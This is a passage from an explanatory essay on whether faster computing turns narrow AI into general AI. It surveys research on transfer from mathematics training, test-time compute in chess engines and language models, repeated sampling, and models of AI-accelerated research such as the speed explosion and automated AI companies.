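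Another explanation is the breadth of the data. AlphaZero had plenty of computing power, but all its experience came from the rules of one game, which contain no information about leases. A huge language model trained only on chess moves would still have the objective of predicting the next token, but it would presumably learn little except chess. This suggests that broad data are necessary, though they aren't sufficient, because a model that is too small or trained too briefly can't absorb much of what they contain.

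The architecture matters too. A language model takes in and puts out tokens, so its input can be a question about a lease and its output can be advice about it. AlphaZero's chess network can't represent the question or the advice. Some architectures also learn more than others from the same text and the same amount of computing, and the figure for algorithmic efficiency partly measures this difference.

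The explanations are compatible, and breadth probably required all three. The data determined what there was to learn, the architecture let one system learn it, and the amount of computing determined how much of it the model learned. GPT-2 fits this account, since it was weak but could already produce some sort of continuation for a text on almost any subject. More training mostly made such models better at things they could already attempt, so they are not really examples of narrow systems becoming general.

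Repeating the same training run on faster chips would only produce the same model sooner. To get a better model, the developer has to use the saved time to train a larger network, add more text or make more passes through it. Faster computers helped make broad models possible by making a much larger computation practical, but people also had to supply the text.

### Does practice at mathematics carry over?

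After a model has learned from text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning, which was also used to train AlphaZero. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful kinds of response more likely. Faster computers allow more of this practice. If practice at mathematics also made a model better at law and conversation, fast practice in one narrow subject could be a route to more general ability.

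Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had improved little elsewhere. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics alone. One learned by reinforcement, and the other by imitating correct solutions from a larger model. The reinforcement copy's average score rose from 27.7 to 53.8 in mathematics and from 45.7 to 53.2 on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. The imitating copy reached 49.8 in mathematics but fell to 21.1 on those other tasks.

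The copy trained with reinforcement learning also improved on other kinds of reasoning, but part of that gain is doubtful. Its score on ACPBench, a planning test, rose from 10.7 to 65.4, but a later study measured the same model without this training at 54.3, so the low starting score may reflect a problem with how the model presented its answers. The average score on the other three tests, which covered science, programming and medicine, rose from about 37 to 46.

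A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, for the machine-learning conference ICML, refined the explanation. The better transfer came from training the model on its own responses, not from reinforcement as such, and supervised training on such responses worked too.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) were less optimistic in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 tests. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.19 in the others. Results varied widely between models. One programming model with seven billion parameters gained 30 points in its own subject and lost 23 elsewhere, while a larger model from the same series gained about 25 points in its own subject and 24 elsewhere.

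Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single field. Training on mathematics improved the model's programming but made it worse at tasks that need specialist knowledge, such as those in law, finance and medicine. They think this is because mathematics and programming both follow strict logical steps, while legal and financial questions require judgement about incomplete information.

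Even the link between mathematics and programming is inconsistent. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that practice at mathematics helped models with puzzles but often made them worse at programming. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically generated problems, models trained on games did poorly at those games but improved by 21.8% in algebra. AlphaZero could never have improved at algebra by playing games. These models presumably could because they had already read a great deal of algebra.

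What a model has learned before the practice seems to matter a great deal. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave the same 48,000 mathematics problems to Qwen3-14B-Base and to Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Their scores, in per cent, often moved in opposite directions outside mathematics:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
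| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Competitive programming | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Cheng and colleagues also asked whether the practice taught the model new ways to reason or made it use some of its existing ones more often. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 answers the Qwen model gave before training with 16 it gave afterward. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later answers used a strategy that was missing from the 16 earlier ones, but the untrained model might have used it too if given more attempts.

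With 1,024 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 90% of the AIME 2024 problems and the trained model solved 83%, although the trained model did far better with a single attempt. That gap is only two problems out of 30, and the trained model led by two problems on the 2025 competition. In a planning puzzle that the untrained model rarely solved, training raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Training can therefore let a model solve more problems within a large but limited number of attempts. Cheng and colleagues show that this can happen without any new strategy, because making a rare strategy more common has the same effect.

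If fast practice in one subject led to generality, more practice should bring more breadth. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between the gains in mathematics and those in other subjects grew during training and then levelled off. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, with the same training algorithm but different subjects and rewards. Training on mathematics with an answer checker raised the score on a programming test from 58.5 to 82.9 and on a conversation test from 4.3 to 29.9.

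The conversation score hardly depended on the number of checkable questions used in training. A model that other researchers had trained from the same starting point, on 230,000 checkable questions from many fields, scored 30.3. The copy that Yin and colleagues trained on 5,000 chat prompts, using a reward from a second model that had learned which answers people prefer, scored 61.2. That copy also did about as well at programming as the copy trained only on mathematics.

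## What more computing time has bought game programs and language models

Training changes a system's program, but a user can also give a finished system more computation for each move or question without changing it. Researchers call this test-time compute. Chess engines have been getting more of it since the 1950s, and it became a major source of progress for language models in about 2024. Researchers and hobbyists have measured how it affects the performance of both.

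### What a doubling is worth in chess

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's average score, counting a draw as half a win, should be

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means a score of about 64%, and a lead of 400 points means about 91%.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) traces chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Their computing power grew about 100-million-fold, and their ratings rose from a novice's level to 3,547. Each tenfold increase in computing power came with an average gain of 242 points, or about 73 per doubling. The Deep Blue team had expected 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed. The 242-point average probably overstates the effect of hardware, because programmers were also improving the software.

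A better test keeps the program fixed. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a LessWrong post from 2021, the engine Stockfish 8 played a copy of itself that had half as much time, and then the test moved down to the slower copy and halved the time again, twelve times in all. The individual steps are noisy, so the table groups them in threes:

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Gain from the last eightfold increase |
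|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1,903 | |
| 34,100 | 2,716 | 813 |
| 273,100 | 3,030 | 314 |
| 2.2 million | 3,240 | 210 |
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | 62 |

Doubling at the lowest level added 335 points, while doubling at the highest added only 14. The decline varies by engine. In *Doubling of time control*, a computer-chess forum test with 3,000 games at each step, the engine Komodo 9.3 gained 144 points from the first doubling of its time and still gained 51 from the eighth.

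Part of this decline comes from how ratings work. Strong engines draw more often, and a player can't gain many points against an opponent that hardly ever loses. A forum member objected that the moves themselves keep getting better with more time, which is probably true. But if the best engines already play almost perfectly, a faster computer can't improve their play much.

Newer designs show the same pattern. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small program by AlphaZero's method for two and a half days on a machine with eight graphics chips. The program had a rating of 1,658 when it played the move its network ranked highest, without any search. It reached 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The tenfold increase from 100 searches to 1,000 added 469 points, while the one from 10,000 to 100,000 added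 137.

The gain also depends on whether the extra computation runs as one faster chain or as several in parallel. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, reports a gain of 218 points from eight times as much time on one processor, and 179 from eight processors in the original time. Braun found that running 16 searches at once made a match about eleven times as fast. The program lost about 45 points when it had 1,000 searches per move, which is within the margin of error, but about 235 when it had only 100. Each search has to start without the results of the others, and when there are few searches per move, none are left to correct the bad choices that result.

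The Stockfish project also measured the effect of memory. Erdil's critic had argued that the chess machines of 1997 had too little of it, perhaps 16 megabytes, to make good use of extra time. In games of about four minutes a side plus a small bonus per move, Stockfish 15.1 was 21 points weaker with 16 megabytes for storing results than with 256, and 95 points weaker with one megabyte. In games a quarter as long, it was only about 48 points weaker with one megabyte. A shortage of memory therefore matters more as searches get longer, as the critic said, but at these lengths the loss is small compared with the gain from extra time. This might not hold for searches thousands of times as long.

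### Better programs against faster machines

Better software has improved chess programs at least as much as faster hardware has. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computation to play as well as the newer one. Good home computers became about eight times as fast in those years, which closed between 30% and 50% of the gap, depending on the rating list. A much older engine, Rebel 6, lost all 1,000 games it played against a modern Stockfish on the same modern computer.

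*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8 would have played at Garry Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997. The programs people had at home did not reach that level until about 2006, so for roughly a decade home computers were fast enough to play that well but lacked the software.

More time doesn't seem to eliminate the difference between programs. According to *Useful data*, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in games of ten seconds a side, but about 16 times as much in games of one minute, so the newer program apparently gains more from extra time. *Chessformer* (2026) reports a similar advantage from changing only the neural network in the engine Leela Chess Zero. A new design about the same size as the old one added more than 100 points at each of three time limits, roughly what Komodo gained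 from its last two doublings.

Extra search has not made a chess engine play anything but chess, and it does not even reliably improve its play in a close variant of the game. In odds chess, the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes how versions of Leela built for odds chess improved with more search only up to a limit, about 800 positions per move when the engine started without its queen, 10,000 without a rook and 20,000 without a knight. Beyond that, they played more like the strongest engines for normal chess, which are worse at the odds game. This is probably because a deep search assumes strong replies, while a player who is a queen down has to hope for mistakes. A different search method fixed the problem and also gained about 150 points against human opponents online.

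### Trading training for search

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power must divide it between training and search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between the two in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex suits this kind of experiment because the board can be any size. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9.

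Between random and perfect play in Hex, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the time. Jones noticed that a simple contest gives the same result. If each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins, a player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two thirds of the time. Perhaps playing Hex amounts to picking the best from a pool of strategies whose size depends on computation, though Jones thought the match could be a coincidence.

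Jones then took networks from different stages of training on the 9 × 9 board and let them search between 1 and 512 positions per move. For the same playing strength, ten times as much training replaced about 15 times as much search. Since 15 is about 10^1.2, strength stays roughly constant as long as

(training computation)^1.2 × (search per move)

stays constant. If a network needs to search 450 positions per move to reach a certain level, one with ten times the training needs to search only about 30.

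This surprised Jones, who had expected search to need much less computing than training. His explanation was that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. But a program is trained once and searches at every move, so the better choice depends on how much it will play. Search also helps only up to a point, because each network's rating eventually levelled off as the search grew.

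*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found a similar relation between training computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago. In Hex, Jones had also looked for sudden jumps in strength as computation increased, which might have meant that a network had reached some key insight, but found only smooth improvement.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

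Language models can use extra time in two main ways. They can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, which is serial computation because each step can use the results of earlier steps. They can also use repeated sampling, in which the model answers the same question many times, and a person or program picks one of the answers. These attempts can run in parallel, and their answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.

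The arithmetic of repeated sampling is simple. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts, and it will almost always do so in a thousand. If the chance per attempt is one in a billion, even 10,000 attempts give it only about a 1 in 100,000 chance. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over a set of problems, is the model's coverage, or pass@k.

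Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage for models of that time on mathematics and programming problems, with up to 10,000 attempts at each:

| Model | Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Real software issues (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | Programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
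| Pythia-160M | Mathematics (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

The best system of the day solved 43% of the software issues in a single attempt, so a much weaker model overtook it through persistence. This could even save money. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved more issues than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price. For most models and tasks, coverage c rose with the number of attempts k roughly as

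c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

where a and b are constants fitted to each case. Over a wide range, each tenfold increase in attempts added a similar number of percentage points.

The result for Pythia-160M, a tiny model, may be partly due to luck. In mathematics, Brown and colleagues counted an attempt as correct if its final answer was right, and 10,000 guesses will match many short numerical answers by chance. They read 105 correct solutions by a larger model to easier problems and found the reasoning sound in more than 90%, but this doesn't rule out guessing by the smaller model.

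### Picking the right answer

High coverage is useful only if someone can recognise a correct answer among thousands of wrong ones. The software issues and programming contests came with tests for checking candidate programs. The mathematical word problems had no such check, so Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer and using a second model to score the candidates. Taking the most common answer fails when the correct one turns up only once in a thousand attempts. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MATH problems, increasing the attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the success rate of the best method for picking an answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

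Even a set of tests may not be enough to identify correct programs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied programs that pass their tests but are still wrong. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a problem are correct, and another 5% are wrong but pass the tests. If the model keeps trying until an attempt passes, the result is correct two times out of three. More attempts make it more likely that one will pass, but they don't make the passing attempt more likely to be correct.

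To measure this, Stroebl and colleagues generated at least 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks. They accepted the programs that passed HumanEval's original tests, then ran those on a much larger set of tests. Weaker models had a higher share of false passes. Several weaker models' accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempt, so those models could not have matched GPT-4o with any amount of computing.

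The problem gets worse if a wrong answer does harm, as a hidden bug can. Harder tasks tend to take more attempts, and on those tasks an answer that passes the check is more likely to be wrong. After a certain number of attempts, the expected harm from continuing outweighs the benefit. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten even if the computing was free. For some weak models it was zero when a bug did more harm than a correct program did good.

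A proof checker doesn't have this weakness, because it accepts only valid proofs. Extra attempts can therefore keep improving results for much longer in formal mathematics. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what it should, but only once per problem.

### Does training reach further than extra attempts?

Reinforcement learning makes models much better at solving mathematics and programming problems on the first attempt. But if the original model could have solved the same problems in a few hundred attempts, the training has mainly saved time.

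In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, success at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. This pattern fits Cheng and colleagues' result for the AIME 2024 competition, where the original model led at 1,024 attempts.

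Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the untrained model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 elementary problems that it rarely got right, and for 24 of them they found at least one solution with valid reasoning. The results were similar in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible.

The trained model is still far more useful in practice, because nobody has to find the one correct answer among 128. But to a large extent, the training enabled the model to do in one attempt what the earlier model could already do in many.

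Results from 2026 mostly agree. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's first-attempt success rate by 2.1 points, while the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and finds that the untrained model solved all of them within 64 attempts. A longer training run did produce what the paper considers a real gain in reasoning, from 30.0% to 40.8%, even after allowing for better answer formatting.

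Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the usual method has trouble reaching new problems. For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts, and attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then strengthens or weakens each attempt according to its advantage:

(rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards + a small constant)

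If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are zero, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Cai and colleagues got around this by using a teacher's help. They gave each model 256 attempts at every problem, then picked ten problems that it could barely solve and ten that it just failed to solve. The model studied worked solutions to these problems before returning to reinforcement learning. They ran this process three times. Across five models, it raised the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Yue and colleagues had also found that learning from a stronger model's solutions widened the range of problems a model could solve. In both cases, the models that could solve more problems had also received new information, which fits Achille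 and Soatto's result that a relevant hint can replace an enormous amount of search.

### How much recent progress came from longer reasoning?

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason at much greater length, so some of the improvement that it brings is really an effect of extra time. The philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the two in 2025. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which can reason before it answers, with the earlier model that he assumed it came from. His method was as follows:

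1. Plot the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it writes, which gives a roughly straight line when the tokens are on a logarithmic scale.
2. Read off the score that the reasoning model would get with only as many tokens as the earlier model used.
3. Credit the gap between the earlier model's score and this one to better training.
4. Credit the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

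| Test | Gain from training | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics problems (MATH level 5) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS Mock AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first of these tests, the reasoning model used up to 30 times as many tokens as the earlier model. Two researchers at Epoch AI had used the same data to attribute about half of the gain to training and half to reasoning. They used the new model's results with reasoning switched off to estimate the effect of training alone. Even then, its answers were about twice as long as the earlier model's, and Ord corrected for this.

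His figures cover one pair of models from one company. The effects of training and computing time are also harder to separate than his percentages suggest, because the earlier model might have gained little from 30 times as many tokens. Reinforcement learning taught the new model to use them, so the gain in the third column required both the training and the extra time.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes a broader version of the claim, that most of the progress in 2025 came from spending more and more on each answer. A model writes more to finish a day's work than ten minutes' work, just as a person would take longer. The post proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. If that fraction stays constant as the tasks get longer, the progress comes from a better model and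 not just from higher spending. Redwood Research suspected that most of the progress in 2025 was of this kind, but its charts illustrate the idea with invented data.

The objection is weaker against Ord's own figures, because both models were tested on the same questions. It matters more for forecasts. If progress required ten times as much computation per answer every year, answers would soon cost more than hiring a person.

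Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's published results that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much reasoning. At that rate, tenfold reinforcement learning replaces only about threefold reasoning, whereas Jones found that tenfold training in Hex replaced somewhat more than tenfold search. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since reinforcement learning is only the last stage of a language model's training. But if Ord is right, developers would need a very large increase in reinforcement learning to replace long reasoning by this method alone.

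A developer can collect the correct answers that a model reached by long reasoning and train the next model to reach them more directly, much as AlphaZero's network learned from its own searches. The next model may then need less computing time per answer.

It is also unclear how much long reasoning differs from many short attempts. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* notes that the curve OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, looks much like the curves for repeated sampling. In both, the score rises by about the same amount each time computation grows tenfold. The essay suggests that o1 probably does better than repeated sampling, but the published curve is not enough to confirm it.

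Whether such slow returns matter depends on what the last few points are worth. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on LessWrong, gives the hypothetical example of a single $100,000 query that could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. Someone might gladly pay a thousand times as much for that, even if the returns look poor on a chart.

### OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release

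On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. About 45% of the manuscripts included proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026).

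A single prompt can use a lot of computing, because the model can reason for hours or a program can run many copies of it and keep the best result. We therefore can't tell from the number of solved problems how much of the success came from extra time and how much from a better model. To find out, someone would have to give the same 4,000 problems to an older model with the same total computation, and to the new model with much less.

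Simple arithmetic suggests that the better model mattered a great deal. If an older model had a one in a billion chance of solving an open problem in one attempt, a thousand times as much computing would raise its chance only to about one in a million. Reaching one in ten would take about a hundred million attempts, or training that made each attempt far more likely to succeed. These numbers are invented, but very small chances are plausible for a weak model because long proofs contain many steps that can go wrong.

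Speed clearly helped in another way, by making it practical to try 4,000 problems in many different areas. No mathematician could seriously attempt that many, and a success rate of 9% would discourage someone who had to spend months on each. A fast system can fail on more than 3,600 problems and still make progress on 372. It also helps that mathematicians or proof checkers can sort the successes from the failures, which would be much harder with 4,000 legal opinions.

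### More problems or more kinds of task?

These measurements support the view that extra time raises the success rate on tasks that a system already has some chance of doing, and that it helps most when something can check the result. The evidence that extra time widens the range of tasks a system can do is much weaker, partly because that range depends on how many attempts are allowed. Gemma-2B solved almost no contest problems when given one attempt at each, but 7.1% when given 10,000. If the range is defined as what the model can solve in one attempt, the extra computing widened it, but only to problems of a kind that the model could already attempt.

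With enough attempts, the boundary between problems a system can and cannot solve disappears. As Yue and colleagues note, even a program that picked words at random would eventually write a correct solution. Such a program would be close to Achille and Soatto's "savant", which solves everything by brute force and learns nothing. Nobody could run it for long enough, so the practical test of a system is which problems it can solve within a realistic number of attempts.

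The best case that more computing time widens the range of tasks a model can do comes from tasks with several dependent steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a model that could search a small collection of texts. To find the nationality of a film's director, the model has to look up who directed the film and then search for that person. If it may search only once, it can only guess the answer or recall it from memory. Running a thousand one-search attempts in parallel would not help, but extra serial time for a second search makes the task possible.

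Zhai and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning could enable the model to solve problems of this kind that it otherwise could not. They gave the model 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, with up to five searches per attempt. The trained model solved five questions that the untrained one never did, and failed on one that the untrained model had solved. They interpreted this as a real expansion in what the model could do, but a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five even if training had made no difference. On mathematics problems without the search tool, each model solved three that the other missed. They also found that training made the model use some of its existing strategies more often, and that most of the improvement came from how it combined the information it had found.

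Even the film question required a model that could already read, write a search query and use the result. Brown and colleagues found that eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, lacked the basic ability to solve programming contest problems. None solved a single problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.

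## Using fast narrow tools to speed up AI research

A narrow system can help produce a general one without becoming general itself. For example, engineers have long used specialised software to design chips, and faster chips made today's language models practical. Running narrow AI faster could therefore lead to AGI indirectly, by helping people or programs develop AI faster. How much it helps depends on how much of the work the fast tools can do and how long the rest takes.

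### The speed explosion

The most extreme version of this idea is the speed explosion, a feedback loop in which AI designers build faster computers, which make the designers faster still. Chalmers quotes a short statement of it that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work. When AIs as capable as human designers take over, their first doubling takes two calendar years. They then run twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one year, and so on:

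2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The first n doublings take 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years, which is always less than four. The tenth would take less than a day and a half, and the twentieth about two minutes. Nobody can manufacture a new chip in two minutes, so the series must break down before the twentieth doubling. Chalmers accepted that physics rules out an infinite series, but he thought the loop might still increase speed far beyond the human level.

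Chalmers credits the argument to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, whose own model was slightly different. In it, the computing power that a dollar buys normally doubles every four years, and it improves faster if there are more computer scientists, human or artificial. Let c be the size of this community compared with its starting size, x the computing power per dollar compared with the start, and R the yearly spending on artificial scientists. Then

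dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

where A = (ln 2)/4. Cheaper computing buys more artificial scientists, who make computing cheaper. For any spending above zero, c reaches infinity in a finite time. That takes about 11 years if the first year's spending would buy a tenth of the original community, and about 21 years if it would buy a hundredth. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would fail at some point, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

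Both versions start with AI that can already do a human designer's job. They explain how that AI might become faster, but not how a narrow system could reach that level. If chess engines replaced the designers, the first doubling would never happen, because a chess engine can't design a chip.

Solomonoff thought the critical step towards human-level AI was a general theory of problem solving, which might take one to 50 years to find. He also considered a shortcut based on a Japanese project of the time, which planned to put many expert systems (programs that apply specialists' knowledge of a single field) into one very large and fast computer. He thought this might produce something superficially like a human-level machine. But expert systems imitate conscious reasoning, so he expected the machine to have serious limitations if the unconscious mind works differently, as many people suspected.

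A speed explosion also doesn't make the designers any more intelligent. Chalmers pointed out that either speed or intelligence could explode without the other. He thought the biggest obstacle to human-level AI was finding the right algorithms, not building faster hardware.

### Narrow tools that improve AI

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, described a route that does start from narrow tools in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. AI development consists of many tasks, such as preparing data, proposing network designs, writing code and testing the results. Developers could automate each task with a specialised service, and these services would help them develop more services faster, including better versions of the existing ones. No single program would have to rewrite itself or do everything. The collection as a whole would be general because it could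 develop a new service whenever someone needed one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* similarly suggests that broad AI could come from a lot of work on narrow AI, if someone joins the parts in the right way.

Drexler's account fills the gap in the speed explosion, because each service can be useful long before any AI reaches human level. But it assumes people can divide AI research into tasks narrow enough for specialised services. If coming up with new ideas is not such a task, people will still have to do it. The AI industry has also taken a somewhat different path, since broad language models now write much of its code.

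Some narrow tools have produced measurable gains. In 2022 Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaTensor, which is based on AlphaZero and treats matrix multiplication as a single-player game. For four-by-four matrices in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, it found a procedure with 47 multiplications, two fewer than the previous best. It also found procedures that multiplied large matrices 10 to 20% faster than the usual ones on particular chips. Neural networks spend much of their time multiplying matrices, so AlphaTensor's results were useful for building other AI systems even though it could play only this one game.

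The gain for a whole project can be much smaller than the gain in one part. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and revise algorithms, had sped up one piece of the code used to train its Gemini models by 23%. This shortened the training by 1%, presumably because that code took only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips.

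Use of such tools has grown much faster than these gains. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* quotes OpenAI as saying in 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI added that adoption figures do not by themselves measure research progress.

### Why a thousandfold speedup can become fivefold

Suppose an AI project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 80 writing code and analysing results and 20 waiting for experiments to run. A tool that does the first part a thousand times as fast cuts those 80 days to about two hours. The experiments still take 20 days, so the whole project is only about five times as fast. In general, if a tool does a share p of the work k times as fast, then

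overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

With p = 0.8 and k = 1,000, the whole project would be 4.98 times as fast. An infinitely fast tool would make it only 5 times as fast. To make it 20 times as fast, tools would have to speed up at least 95% of the work.

The same arithmetic limits the speed explosion. Suppose the first doubling takes two years, and every doubling includes 0.4 years of manufacturing, which faster designers can't shorten. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and so on, but never less than 0.4. Ten of them take about 7.2 years instead of just under four, and speed never becomes infinite.

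Yudkowsky later examined a similar case in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that the engineers could use but not copy them. He did not claim to know how much faster chips would then improve, but he doubted that the pace would rise tenfold, since the engineers would still have to think, hold meetings and build factories.

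The formula treats each part of the work as fixed, but researchers who have more time to think may need fewer experiments. If careful planning halved the 20 days of waiting, the project would be almost ten times as fast instead of five times. The effect of fast AI researchers therefore depends heavily on how far thinking can replace experiments.

### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, an essay from 2025, approaches this dispute by comparing three imaginary companies. Each has the same total computing power, equal to running 10 million H100 chips for a year:

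| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, including some of the best | All among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents that company after AI takes over its research. Its AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year, but the chips are 50 times as slow relative to their pace.

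The essay's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. If having much less labour slows research that much, having much more should speed it up. By this reasoning, AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and the essay's best guess is 20 times. Someone who expects almost no speedup has to explain why extra labour stops being useful at just the level human companies have reached, since a civilisation of slower thinkers could have made the same claim about its own level.

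Even the guess of 20 allows for a severe bottleneck, because AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much labour (50 times as many workers for 50 times as long), and its workers are also better.

The two comparisons may also differ. A week is awkwardly short for people, who need time to start a project and switch between tasks. Large teams duplicate work, which is why the essay gives SlowCorp only five times fewer staff but AutomatedCorp 50 times more. Solomonoff expected machines to have an advantage here because the parts of one large machine would share information much better than separate scientists do. He thought doubling the machine's capacity would therefore more than double its output.

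Another objection is that companies may already have a good balance between labour and computing. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water would grow far less wheat, but a hundred times as much water would hardly help. The essay's reply is that AI researchers' computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years after AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012. If computing stayed useful over that range, research seems unlikely to depend on a narrow balance between labour and computing.

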